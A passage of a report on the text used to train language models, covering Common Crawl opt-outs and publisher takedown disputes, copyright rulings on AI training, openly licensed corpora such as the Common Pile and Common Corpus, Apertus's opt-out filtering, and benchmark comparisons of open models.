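A robots.txt rule affects only future visits. Pages that CCBot copied before the rule appeared stay in the older snapshots, and in every dataset made from them, unless someone deletes them. A US publishers' association demanded such deletion in June 2026 (Southern (2026), in *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*). A new rule also doesn't remove anything from models already trained on the text.

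Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled 25,000 web addresses from each FineWeb-Edu release since 2015, all from domains among the million most visited, and checked whether Common Crawl could still fetch them. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that had closed those pages to its crawler by August 2025, so someone building a dataset only from new crawls could not collect that text again.

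They also tested whether newer crawls had become less educational. They scored 10,000 pages from each FineWeb release with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and the share of tokens that passed its threshold rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then. This is only partly reassuring, because fluent machine-written text, a growing part of the newer web, may score well without replacing the pages that are no longer crawled.

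For now the restrictions have little effect on the volume of text, because C4 and DCLM's pool date from before them and a year of new crawling adds only a few per cent to the raw supply. They have a larger effect on how recent the text is. The archive contains much more reliable journalism from 2019 than it is likely to contain from 2026, so models trained on open data may learn about recent events mainly from the sites that stayed open. Some builders also lose older text because they apply today's robots.txt rules to old snapshots, which a later section covers.

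If a site owner removes the rule blocking CCBot, the crawler will return, but it cannot copy pages that disappeared while it was blocked or earlier versions of pages that changed.

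## Licences, takedowns and the dispute over Common Crawl

Dolma, FineWeb and Dolma 3 are all released under the Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-By), an open licence. Anyone may copy, change and redistribute the collection, even commercially, as long as they credit it. But the licence expressly excludes the individual contents. Ai2 and Hugging Face license only their own rights in the collection, and the copyright in each page stays with its owner, usually the author or publisher.

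### What a dataset licence covers

A collection can have legal protection separate from that of its contents. Copyright protects an original selection or arrangement of material, and EU law gives a further right to anyone who invests substantially in assembling a database. FineWeb's ODC-By licence covers these rights, but not the copyright in individual pages. If FineWeb contains Marta's page about mending a flat tyre, a researcher can filter the dataset and publish the result with a credit to Hugging Face. A cycling magazine that printed Marta's instructions from FineWeb would still need her permission.

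*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a corpus of 81.1 million academic papers that Ai2 released under ODC-By. The licence allows free reuse of the assembled metadata, while the papers' authors keep whatever copyright they have. Builders usually can't tell which web pages their authors have openly licensed, because most pages lack the metadata to show it.

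Common Crawl doesn't supply the missing permission either, since it copies pages without asking. According to an older version of its FAQ, users generally can't republish crawled data unless fair use allows it. Fair use is the US rule that permits some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. Hugging Face needs fair use or a similar exception to publish FineWeb, and so does anyone who trains a model on it.

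### Removal requests from 2023 to 2025

The New York Times asked Common Crawl in July 2023 to remove its articles. In its later lawsuit against OpenAI, the Times counted at least 16 million records from its websites in the archive. By November 2023, a Times spokesperson had said the paper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* covers this request and several others.

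The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders, wrote to Common Crawl in July 2024. In September the alliance announced in *Common Crawl web archive stops illegal copying of Danish media houses' content* (2024) that Common Crawl had stopped copying the alliance's members' sites and would review its existing data. In December Common Crawl's lawyer told the alliance that about 50% of the members' content was gone. Other publishers heard that removal was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete. Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* reports that Common Crawl also removed 2 million articles at the request of BREIN, a Dutch anti-piracy foundation.

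In September 2025 Common Crawl began publishing a list of every legal opt-out request it had received. Common Crawl (2025) explained that many users of its data did not know about these requests. Dataset builders can use the list to see which sites have objected, but they still decide whether to drop the pages.

On 4 November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that the archive still held large numbers of articles from the Times, the Danish publishers and others. The storage system's timestamps indicated that no content file had been modified since 2016. Yet Common Crawl's search page showed "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, and gave similar wrong results for more than 1,000 other domains. At least one publisher had used the search page and concluded that its articles were gone.

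Common Crawl replied the same day with *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), which denies lying to publishers and explains that it can't edit archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl filters the addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its search tools. It argues that the "no captures" message reflects how the index is built and was never meant as legal confirmation of removal.

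This reply confirms that the old files still hold the articles, which largely settles the factual question. It does not explain what a lawyer could have meant by saying that half of the content had been removed. Deleting pages is possible. An archive file stores pages one after another, and an index records where each page begins, so deleting a page means rewriting the file and correcting the index. That would be expensive in so large an archive, and researchers could no longer verify their saved copies against the originals. These are good reasons never to edit the files, but Common Crawl could have told publishers about this policy from the start.

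Publishers and Common Crawl also disagree about paywalls. Common Crawl denies going behind them, and it does not log in to any site. But many news sites send the full article to every visitor, then run a script in the browser that hides it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, saves only what the server sends and doesn't run the script, so the archive ends up with full articles that publishers meant to sell.

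### The letters of 2026

Two trade groups took up the complaint in 2026. The News/Media Alliance, which represents newspapers and magazines, wrote to Common Crawl on 29 April on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). The alliance wanted Common Crawl to delete content on request and to prohibit the use of its archive for AI in its terms. It also wanted the opt-out list to warn users against unauthorized use and to include licensing contacts for publishers that request this. The alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* sets out the full list of demands.

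In June, Digital Content Next (DCN), whose members include the Associated Press, the New York Times, Bloomberg and NPR, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. According to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026), DCN demanded that Common Crawl immediately stop collecting, keeping or sharing DCN members' protected content, and remove what the datasets already held. It argued that Common Crawl had "flagrantly infringed" copyright by creating the datasets and by sharing them with AI companies that it knew were copying the text. DCN's lawyers were also considering whether Common Crawl's earlier assurances about removal amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation.

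Most of the News/Media Alliance's demands would let Common Crawl keep an archive that excludes publishers who ask to be left out. In the second letter, DCN rejects that arrangement because "copyright law is not an opt-out regime". If a court agreed, Common Crawl would need permission for every page, which is impossible for a crawl of 41 million hosts.

Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, declined to comment on DCN's letter. His forum post from the same week, *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026), doesn't mention the letter but describes Common Crawl's work on standards that let websites state how others may use their pages. As Southern observes, such standards still leave it to websites to opt out, which is what DCN objects to.

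Common Crawl has kept crawling, and its *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 768 million pages from addresses that CCBot had never visited. Publishers do not seem to have sued Common Crawl, but they have begun to pursue other suppliers of text. In November the Times and a group of regional newspapers accused Brave, a browser and search company, of being a "dealer" in scraped news that it sells to AI developers (Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*). Common Crawl charges nothing for its data, which should help it in a fair-use case. In its letter, DCN anticipates this defence by accusing Common Crawl of marketing free data to companies that train commercial models.

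### What each side argues

Publishers' main argument is commercial. Thomas Heldrup of the Danish Rights Alliance says free copies leave AI developers little reason to buy a licence. Publishers also think it unfair that they must find each archive, ask it to stop, and check whether it did.

Common Crawl argues that it keeps a public record of the web that would otherwise exist only inside large companies, and that it serves many fields besides AI. It told a UK government consultation that copyright law should make text and data mining easier. Critics point out that OpenAI and Anthropic each gave it $250,000 in 2023. Common Crawl replies that such donations cover a small fraction of its costs and give donors no control. Its executive director, Rich Skrenta, told The Atlantic that publishers who didn't want their content on the internet shouldn't have put it there. That argument is weak, because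 putting a page online doesn't surrender the copyright in it.

A compromise might regulate how people use the archive rather than the archive itself. Stefan Baack, formerly a researcher at Mozilla, suggested that Common Crawl require users to credit it, so that publishers could trace where their text went. Skrenta decided against this, saying that policing users is not Common Crawl's job: "We're just a bunch of dusty bookshelves." The News/Media Alliance has proposed a stricter condition, a ban on AI use. This would mainly affect open projects. Hugging Face and Ai2 publish their data, so anyone could see them breaking the terms, while a company that keeps its training data secret could break them unnoticed.

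If Common Crawl did delete the publishers' articles, open corpora would lose little text, since reliable news outlets supply well under 1% of FineWeb's tokens. But nobody could rebuild FineWeb or DCLM-Baseline exactly from the archive, and existing copies of the corpora would still contain the articles. C4, for example, was downloaded from Hugging Face almost 200,000 times in July and August 2024.

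### Takedowns that broke open research

Books3 held almost 200,000 books copied from a pirate site. It made up about 12% of The Pile, a mixed corpus from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance had Books3 taken offline, and the official download of The Pile became unavailable too. EleutherAI had trained its Pythia models on The Pile so that researchers could study how a model's behaviour depends on its data. The models are still available, but anyone who wants to repeat their training in full now needs an unofficial copy of Books3. Versions of The Pile without the disputed parts exist, but training on them would produce different models.

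Earlier papers are affected as well. Carlini and colleagues found that memorization grows with the logarithm of the number of copies of a text, using models trained on The Pile and counting the copies in that corpus. The result still stands, and later researchers can test the idea on other data, but they can't easily check the original counts.

The MATH benchmark disappeared from Hugging Face after Art of Problem Solving, a company that publishes competition mathematics, sent a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). MATH contains 12,500 competition problems and was one of the most widely used tests of mathematical ability. The DMCA, a US law, protects a host from damages for what its users upload if it removes the material promptly after a valid notice. The uploader can object, but the host has a strong incentive to remove the material first, and the claim may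 never reach a judge. Testing programs that fetched MATH from Hugging Face stopped working. Other copies circulate, so the damage was smaller than with Books3, but researchers who use them have to check that they have the same questions.

Developers occasionally withdraw models as well. Edwin Rijgersberg withdrew GEITje, an open Dutch model, after complaints that its training data included a Dutch corpus containing copyrighted text. Langlais and colleagues point out that developers lose a sizeable investment when this happens, and that many of them are independent or work in small research organizations.

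LAION, a German non-profit that publishes links to captioned images, shows a better way to handle a removal. It withdrew its dataset in 2023 after researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse material, and in 2024 it released a cleaned version that later work could name. The same practice would help with copyright removals. A builder can publish a numbered version after each round of deletions, with a list of the documents removed. Researchers still can't reproduce old results exactly, but they can see how far the data has changed.

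### Why open builders are easier to sue

A copyright owner who sues has to show that the defendant copied the work. A text search is enough to show this for an open corpus, but for a closed one the owner often has to sue on indirect evidence and then get a court to order disclosure. Meta's paper on the first LLaMA listed Books3 among its sources, and the authors who sued in July 2023 quoted the paper in their complaint. Meta described the data for Llama 2, released that same month, much more vaguely.

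Disclosure can take years. The Times sued in December 2023, but the public did not learn some of what the newspapers allege about OpenAI's sources until autumn 2026, from a partly redacted 92-page brief. The newspapers allege that Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy of the Bing search index and ran a secret crawler for it, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026). These are one side's claims, and no outsider could have tested them by searching a public dataset.

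Publishing a corpus adds a second legal problem, because copyright covers distribution as well as copying. A company that trains on articles privately only copies them, but a builder who releases a corpus also distributes its articles to everyone who downloads it. US law allows damages without proof of loss, normally at least $750 per registered work, so a non-profit that lost a suit over 10,000 registered articles could owe at least $7.5 million.

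Secrecy hasn't kept the large companies out of court, because rich defendants attract lawsuits even when the evidence is hard to get. beSpacific's *Mark Zuckerberg sued for copyright infringement by Elsevier, book publishers* (2026) reports 105 US copyright suits against AI companies by early May 2026. In June, the owners of nearly 400 local newspapers sued Microsoft and OpenAI (Richner Communications' *Complaint* (2026)). Builders of open datasets are more likely to receive a legal letter than a lawsuit, and most can't afford to fight it.

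This gives developers a reason to hide their data. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) add that AI companies consistently lobby against laws that would force disclosure, citing trade secrecy and free speech. Macpherson and Tumadóttir expect the resulting deals between large developers and large rights holders to shut out everyone else.

### US rulings on training

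Three federal judges ruled on fair use and AI training in 2025.

| Case | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (February) | Ross copied Westlaw's case summaries to train a competing legal search tool. This was not fair use. |
| Bartz v. Anthropic (June) | Training Claude on books was fair use, and so was scanning books that Anthropic had bought. Building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. |
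| Kadrey v. Meta (June) | Training Llama on the plaintiffs' books was fair use on the evidence they had presented. |

The Anthropic and Meta decisions are more encouraging to model developers than to dataset builders. In the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup noted that the company had not shared its scans of purchased books with outsiders, whereas a public corpus is shared with everyone. In the Meta case, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that training without permission would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing works, but he found that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of this. He also left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed books while downloading them through a file-sharing network. *How do data owners say no* (2025) notes that pirated sources remained contentious in both cases even after the judges accepted the training. Anthropic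 agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over its pirated library. A builder can therefore expect little protection for a collection like Books3.

The legal question is different for ordinary web pages, because Common Crawl copied them from sites that served them to any visitor. In September 2026, the news publishers asked the court to rule that OpenAI and Microsoft had infringed their copyrights. A decision on that motion would be more relevant to open corpora than the book cases are, because it concerns articles taken from websites.

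The publishers' claim that OpenAI's text extractors stripped out copyright notices should worry dataset builders in particular. The DMCA forbids removing such information while knowing, or having reason to know, that this will help infringement. Trafilatura and resiliparse routinely delete footers, and C4's punctuation rule would have deleted Marta's byline. The builders of open corpora do this to get cleaner text, so the knowledge requirement should protect most of them, but keeping each page's address and copyright notice as metadata would be an easy precaution.

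In November 2024 a federal judge dismissed a suit by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet, which accused OpenAI of stripping copyright management information, such as author names and copyright notices, from articles in its training data. The judge held that the sites had not shown the concrete harm a plaintiff needs to sue in federal court. The ruling favours dataset builders, but it concerned only the removal of this information, so it doesn't protect anyone against an ordinary infringement claim.

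### EU rules on text mining and disclosure

EU law has written exceptions instead of fair use. The 2019 copyright directive lets research organizations copy works they can lawfully access to mine them for scientific research, and owners can't opt out. Anyone else, including a company, may also mine such works unless the owner has reserved the right. For online material, the reservation must be in a suitable form, such as a machine-readable one. A robots.txt rule is the obvious candidate, and signatories to the European Commission's voluntary code of practice for AI developers commit to obeying robots.txt.

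A court in Hamburg applied the research exception to a public dataset in September 2024. The photographer Robert Kneschke had sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures to check it against its caption. The court found that the download counted as scientific research, even though companies could later use the dataset, and an appeal court upheld the result in December 2025. But LAION publishes links, while FineWeb and Dolma contain the text itself. The directive's exceptions permit copying for text mining, but not giving the copies to the public. A text corpus on an open website therefore has a weaker legal defence in Europe than LAION had.

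Common Crawl's old snapshots still contain pages from sites that have since reserved their rights. A dataset builder who downloads a site's 2019 pages today makes a new copy, and the safer reading is that a reservation the site made in 2024 applies to that copy too.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer new general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting copyright, including machine-readable reservations of rights, and to publish a summary of their training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork but not from these duties. The Commission's template for the summary asks companies to name the large public datasets they used and to list the 10% of scraped web domains from which they took the most text. Smaller companies can give a shorter list.

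Ai2 could fill in such a form from the data it already publishes. The summary will reveal more about closed developers' data than most of them have disclosed in years, because a newspaper can check whether its domain is listed. But it won't show which articles a company copied, so a publisher can prove much more about Olmo 3 than about a closed model trained on the same pages.

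## Corpora built only from text that may be reused

Some dataset builders have adopted stricter rules so that they depend less on fair use and similar exceptions. One approach uses only text that has no copyright or that its owner has licensed for any use, which excludes most of the web. Another keeps ordinary web pages but removes sites whose owners have refused AI crawlers, even from snapshots taken before the refusal. This has so far excluded less than a tenth of the web.

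### The Common Pile

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Common Pile v0.1* whether text under open licences is enough to train a good model. They count a licence as open if it lets anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose. This includes the Creative Commons licences CC BY, which requires credit, and CC BY-SA, which also requires adaptations to carry the same licence. It excludes licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation. The Common Pile also includes public-domain text, such as US federal documents and books whose copyright has expired. It leaves out text written by language models, because it is unclear whether anyone can put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

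An owner who chose an open licence may not have had AI training in mind. Crediting authors is also difficult in practice, because a dataset can list them but nobody can yet reliably trace a model's answer to the documents that influenced it.

The collection has 30 sources, mostly in English, and 7.6 terabytes of raw text. That figure overstates the usable text, because 63% of it is code and filtering removed about 95% of the code. After filtering all the sources, Kandpal and colleagues had 1.84 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens at the four bytes per token that their figures imply. The table shows the main sources and how often the first training run used each.

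| Source | Filtered size (GB) | Times used | Share of training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patents | 661 | 0.25 | 4.1% |
| Program code | 260 | 2 | 13.0% |
| Open-access papers (peS2o) | 183 | 6 | 27.4% |
| Biomedical papers (PubMed Central) | 147 | 1 | 3.7% |
| Public-domain books, four collections | 138 | 0.25 or 1 | 2.1% |
| Stack Exchange | 90 | 6 | 13.5% |
| US court decisions | 78 | 1 | 1.9% |
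| Web pages under Creative Commons licences | 58 | 6 | 8.7% |
| Wikipedia and its sister projects | 57 | 6 | 8.6% |

Kandpal and colleagues set these proportions by training a small model on each of the larger sources and comparing the scores. The amount of text in a source was a poor predictor of its usefulness. Patents make up 36% of the filtered text, but their wording is so repetitive that the mix uses only a quarter of them.

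### Why licence labels are often wrong

The Common Pile's web pages come from 52 Common Crawl snapshots. A program kept every page that contained a CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0 marker (CC0 gives up all rights). Kandpal and colleagues then checked by hand the 1,000 domains that supplied the most text, and found that the licence covered all the writing on only 537. On many of the others, the marker applied to a photograph or one part of the site. Langlais and colleagues describe the same problem with blogs, where each photo or article on a page may have its own licence.

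Labels can be wrong in several other ways:

- People upload work they don't own under a licence they had no right to grant, which Kandpal and colleagues call "license laundering". They found it on YouTube and removed wikis full of song lyrics and transcripts for this reason.
- Owners write vague or contradictory notices, such as "All rights reserved / CC-BY".
- Many sites show the licence as an image, so a program that searches the text misses it.

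The two largest openly licensed corpora handle the risk of mislabelled licences differently. Langlais and colleagues selected papers by the licence listed in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific documents, and included transcripts of about 2.1 million YouTube videos labelled CC BY. Kandpal and colleagues rejected OpenAlex because its licence information is known to be inaccurate. For YouTube, they picked about 2,000 channels by hand and transcribed 1.1 million videos. They acknowledge that some mislabelled text may remain, and that a public-domain government report can quote a book still in copyright.

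Checking by hand leaves only 58 gigabytes of web text, which is about 14.5 billion tokens, or a thousandth of FineWeb's original size. Including the other half of Common Crawl's snapshots would probably add only a modest amount, because the same pages recur so often across snapshots.

### How good the Comma models are

Kandpal and colleagues first compared several datasets using FineWeb's ablation set-up. They call the filtered and reweighted Common Pile "Comma." KL3M and the Open License Corpus are earlier collections of reusable text.

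| Dataset | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 36.2 |
| Open License Corpus | 27.5 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 37.3 |
| Common Corpus | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 37.6 |
| The Pile | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 39.6 |
| Comma | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 40.8 |
| OSCAR (lightly filtered web text) | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 40.9 |
| FineWeb | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 43.7 |

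Comma matches FineWeb on academic questions but falls well behind on the common-sense tests HellaSwag and PIQA. It is clearly better than the other reusable collections, though the tests are in English, which puts Common Corpus at a disadvantage because much of its text is not. KL3M scores low because its builders read licences even more strictly. They rejected CC BY-SA, which rules out Wikipedia and leaves almost nothing except government documents.

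They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Comma v0.1-1T, on a trillion tokens and compared it with models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens of unlicensed text. The last column is this report's own average of the published scores, excluding HumanEval and the other programming test.

| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | All 11 tests | Without programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
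| Comma v0.1-1T | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| OpenLLaMA | 40.3 | 72.6 | 27.6 | 54.5 | 59.8 |
| MPT | 30.2 | 77.6 | 27.3 | 54.3 | 59.7 |
| StableLM | 45.2 | 75.6 | 23.1 | 54.0 | 59.9 |
| Llama 1 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| RedPajama-INCITE | 27.8 | 70.3 | 11.1 | 48.6 | 56.4 |

Comma has the highest average, but only because of its scores on the two programming tests. On the other nine tests it is about a point behind four of its five rivals. Kandpal and colleagues write that it wins on more than half the tests, which is true if StableLM is left out, but with StableLM included it wins five of the 11. The rivals also date from 2023, before builders had learned to filter web text as well as they do now. Still, it is a considerable achievement for a model trained only on reusable text to keep up with models that could draw on the whole web.

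A second model, Comma v0.1-2T, was competitive with Llama 2 and other 7-billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion tokens. Its training went through the first model's mixture twice, so some sources appeared 16 times. Kandpal and colleagues think a mixture designed for 2 trillion tokens would do better.

### Common Corpus

Common Corpus, from the French company Pleias, is larger and covers more languages. It has just under 2 trillion tokens in six collections: government documents (407 billion tokens), code (283 billion), old books and newspapers, scientific papers, a few websites such as Wikipedia, and facts from the Wikidata database written out as text. Stasenko and Langlais put the non-English share at over 40% in *Announcing Common Corpus*. French is the largest language after English, and nine languages have at least 10 billion tokens each.

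Langlais and colleagues report that most of the corpus is in the public domain. Government documents account for only a fifth, so old books and newspapers probably supply at least a third of the corpus. These include about 2 million volumes from the Internet Archive, many from the 18th and 19th centuries.

Old print has to be scanned and converted to text by software, which misreads worn type and runs columns together. Pleias therefore built one tool to estimate how many errors a document has and another, OCRonos, to correct them. On badly damaged pages, OCRonos can rewrite the text instead of correcting it. The announcement describes OCRonos as a model with 124 million parameters, but the later paper describes a version based on Meta's Llama 3 8B. The licensing doubts that led Kandpal and colleagues to avoid model-written text would also apply to any text the Llama version rewrote.

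Old books also contain attitudes that few people would want a chatbot to repeat, so Langlais and colleagues trained a classifier to find toxic passages in several languages. To protect privacy, they replaced phone numbers, email addresses and similar details with realistic fake ones, so a model still learns what such details look like.

Langlais and colleagues trained two small models on the corpus. The larger, with 1.2 billion parameters, scored 79.7% on a test of grammar in many languages, about the same as Google's Gemma 3 1B (79.9%). On two multilingual tests of everyday reasoning, where guessing would score about 50%, it scored 52.6% and 54.1%, against 59.4% and 59.3% for Gemma. Langlais and colleagues call the results comparable to those of similar models, which is fair for grammar but overstates how well the model did on reasoning.

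### What openly licensed text lacks

The weak scores on everyday reasoning have a common cause, which is that openly licensed writing comes mostly from scientists, programmers, wiki editors and public bodies. People who write about their hobbies rarely think about licences, and a page without one is under copyright by default. The invented page about mending a flat tyre has no licence notice, so neither corpus could include it. A model trained on either corpus might instead learn about tyres from an encyclopedia article, a patent or a very old manual.

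Kandpal and colleagues cite a finding that HellaSwag scores depend most on text such as personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sports, which are scarce in the Common Pile. Books can't fill the gap, because when Kandpal and colleagues collected their text, US copyright had expired only on books published before 1929.

This text also differs from that in other open corpora. Langlais and colleagues examined FineWeb's 1,000 largest domains and found that less than 2% of the pages overlapped with Common Corpus. Builders willing to use web text can therefore add either corpus to it and gain mostly new material.

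### How Apertus handles opt-outs

The second design starts from the web. Apertus is a pair of fully open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. They were trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, applied websites' newer robots.txt rules to Common Crawl's old snapshots:

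1. They ranked websites by how much text they supplied to FineWeb and FineWeb2, and took the top million English and top million non-English domains.
2. They downloaded each site's robots.txt as it stood in January 2025.
3. If a site barred any one of a list of AI crawlers, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Common Crawl, or barred all crawlers, they removed its text from every snapshot from 2013 to 2024.

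This step removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. The English text, a larger and less strictly filtered version of FineWeb-Edu, shrank from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens. The report lists FineWeb2 at 47 trillion tokens before this step, which can't be right for a corpus of 20 terabytes, so the percentage is more reliable than the totals.

The rule is strict because it treats a site that blocks one company's crawler as refusing all of them. Of the removed English documents that the report counts, 82% came from sites that barred OpenAI's crawler, and only 64% from sites that barred Common Crawl's. The rule is lenient in other respects, since Hernández-Cano and colleagues kept sites that had gone offline or had no robots.txt, and did not check sites outside the top million. They also did not apply terms of service, which restrict far more text than robots.txt does.

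They replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, but not in mathematics and code, where the patterns used to find them matched too many harmless strings. In nine languages, they also dropped the 5% of web documents that a classifier scored as most toxic, except in collections that were already strictly filtered.

To stop the models reciting their training text, they used the Goldfish loss, which ignores about one token in 50 when measuring the model's errors during training. A hash of the preceding 50 tokens determines which tokens to ignore, so every exact copy of a passage has the same gaps. A model reciting a 500-token article would have to guess about ten tokens. The gaps did no visible harm in a test with 8-billion-parameter models. The model trained this way scored slightly higher than an ordinary one on MMLU (27.0 against 24.5) and HellaSwag (50.3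 against 49.7).

### What a model loses when sites opt out

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested the opt-out rule. They removed the opted-out sites from FineWeb-Edu, using the same list of crawlers, and trained identical 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with and without those sites. The model trained on everything averaged 42.5 on ten general tests, and the one trained on the filtered text averaged 42.8. That lead comes entirely from Winogrande, a common-sense test. On the other nine tests, the filtered model averaged 0.3 points lower, though both models had the same score on MMLU.

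They also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not these had opted out. This cut another 4% of the tokens and left the average at 42.6. The model also did no worse on questions about recent events and politics.

Both datasets were much larger than the 100 billion tokens each model was trained on, so the experiment measured the effect of changing the kind of text, not the amount. Filtering had slightly reduced the share of news and science pages and raised that of personal blogs. The filtered model did worse on factual questions based on tables and lists and on those worded to mislead.

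Fan and colleagues tested for performance losses in individual subjects by taking a model already trained on 1.6 trillion filtered tokens and training it on another 100 billion, with or without text from the largest opted-out sites in one field.

| Field restored | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Questions from Reuters articles | 65.1 | 64.6 |
| News | Facts that change over time | 52.8 | 54.1 |
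| Medicine | Questions from biomedical research | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Medicine | Claims about public health and science | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| Mathematics and science | School and college science questions | 90.0 | 90.0 |

They conclude that only medicine shows a consistent loss. The opted-out medical sites, such as WebMD and Healthline, held about 10 billion tokens, against 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for mathematics and science, so medicine had the best chance of showing an effect. But the text was added in its natural proportion, which would make medicine only about 0.2% of the final 100 billion tokens. A gain of two points from so little text is surprising, and in the shorter version of the experiment one of the two medical scores fell slightly. The evidence for a loss in medicine is therefore weak, though the loss is plausible.

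The models were small, and Fan and colleagues warn that larger ones memorize more and might lose more when good sources disappear.

### Copies on other sites

An opt-out applies to a website but not to copies of its text on other sites. Suppose Marta bars OpenAI's crawler from her site, and Jonas copies her page about mending a tyre to his site, which doesn't bar the crawler. Apertus's rule removes Marta's page from every snapshot but keeps Jonas's copy.

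Fan and colleagues measured how common this is by searching for documents that shared a run of 50 tokens with articles from three opted-out sites.

| Site | Matching documents before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% |

The share of documents matching the New York Times fell by only a quarter. Many of the remaining matches were articles that other sites had republished or quoted at length. The other two rows are weaker evidence of leakage. Medical Xpress republishes press releases, so a match may come from the university that wrote the release, and one match with Stack Exchange was a poem by Edgar Allan Poe. Counting summaries, which the search can't find, would make the amount of surviving content larger.

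This weakens the claim that such a corpus respects owners' wishes. It also helps explain why the filter reduces model performance so little, since a model can learn the same facts from sites that stayed open. The filter still reduces copying somewhat. When Fan and colleagues gave their models the opening of a New York Times article, the longest passage matching the original averaged 21.3 with filtering and 23.1 without. On multiple-choice questions about the articles, the filtered model scored 27.5% and the unfiltered model 28.9%, both barely above guessing.

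To remove copies as well, builders would have to search the whole corpus for text from every opted-out site. They can already do this with their deduplication tools, but they would have to decide whether a long quotation counts as a copy.

### Comparing the costs

| Design | Text available | Average score | Score with ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable text, strict checks (Common Pile) | 0.46 trillion tokens | 40.8 | 43.7 |
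| Reusable text, many languages (Common Corpus) | 2.0 trillion tokens | 37.6 | 43.7 |
| Web text without opted-out sites | 4.5 of 4.9 trillion tokens | 42.8 | 42.5 |

The first two rows come from Kandpal and colleagues' small models and the last from Fan and colleagues' test, which used different benchmarks, so scores can be compared only within a row.

The shortage of reusable text matters more than the three-point gap in the first row. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, one pass over the filtered Common Pile is enough to train a model with 23 billion parameters, but at the 600 tokens per parameter that some developers now use, it is enough for a model with less than 1 billion. Langlais and colleagues also consider Common Corpus large enough only for small models.

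Honouring opt-outs removes little text for now but will probably remove more. When a site bars AI crawlers, Apertus's procedure also removes the pages collected from it earlier, so repeating the procedure with today's robots.txt files would probably keep less of the same snapshots. The supply of reusable text, meanwhile, is growing. About 3.8 terabytes of the raw Common Pile, roughly half, dates from 2020 or later, though much of that is presumably code.

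## How models trained on open data compare

Builders who train on the filtered web have far more text than those who keep to reusable sources, and their models perform closer to models whose training data is secret. Li and colleagues gave strong early evidence of this in 2024, when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM-Baseline. It scored 64% on MMLU, compared with 63% for Mistral's model of the same size and 66% for Meta's Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 took 6.6 times as much compute as the DCLM model, because Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens and gave it slightly more parameters. MAP-Neo, the best earlier model with open data, scored 6.6 points below the DCLM model despite using more compute.

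Those scores are now history. Fully open models have improved a great deal since 2024, and so have their rivals.

### Olmo 3 and its rivals

Ettinger and colleagues compared Olmo 3.1 Think, a version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step before answering, with other downloadable models. The table shows some of their results. AIME is a mathematics competition for American school students, LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and PopQA asks short factual questions, many about obscure people and things.

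| Model | Type | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | MMLU | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Fully open | 78.1 | 83.3 | 57.5 | 86.4 | 30.9 |
| K2-V2 Instruct 70B | Fully open | 70.3 | 78.4 | 64.0 | 88.4 | 32.2 |
| Olmo 2 Instruct 32B | Fully open | 0.9 | 10.6 | 36.4 | 77.1 | 37.2 |
| Apertus Instruct 70B | Fully open | 0.1 | 9.7 | 27.9 | 70.2 | 33.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Open-weight | 70.9 | 90.2 | 67.3 | 88.8 | 30.7 |
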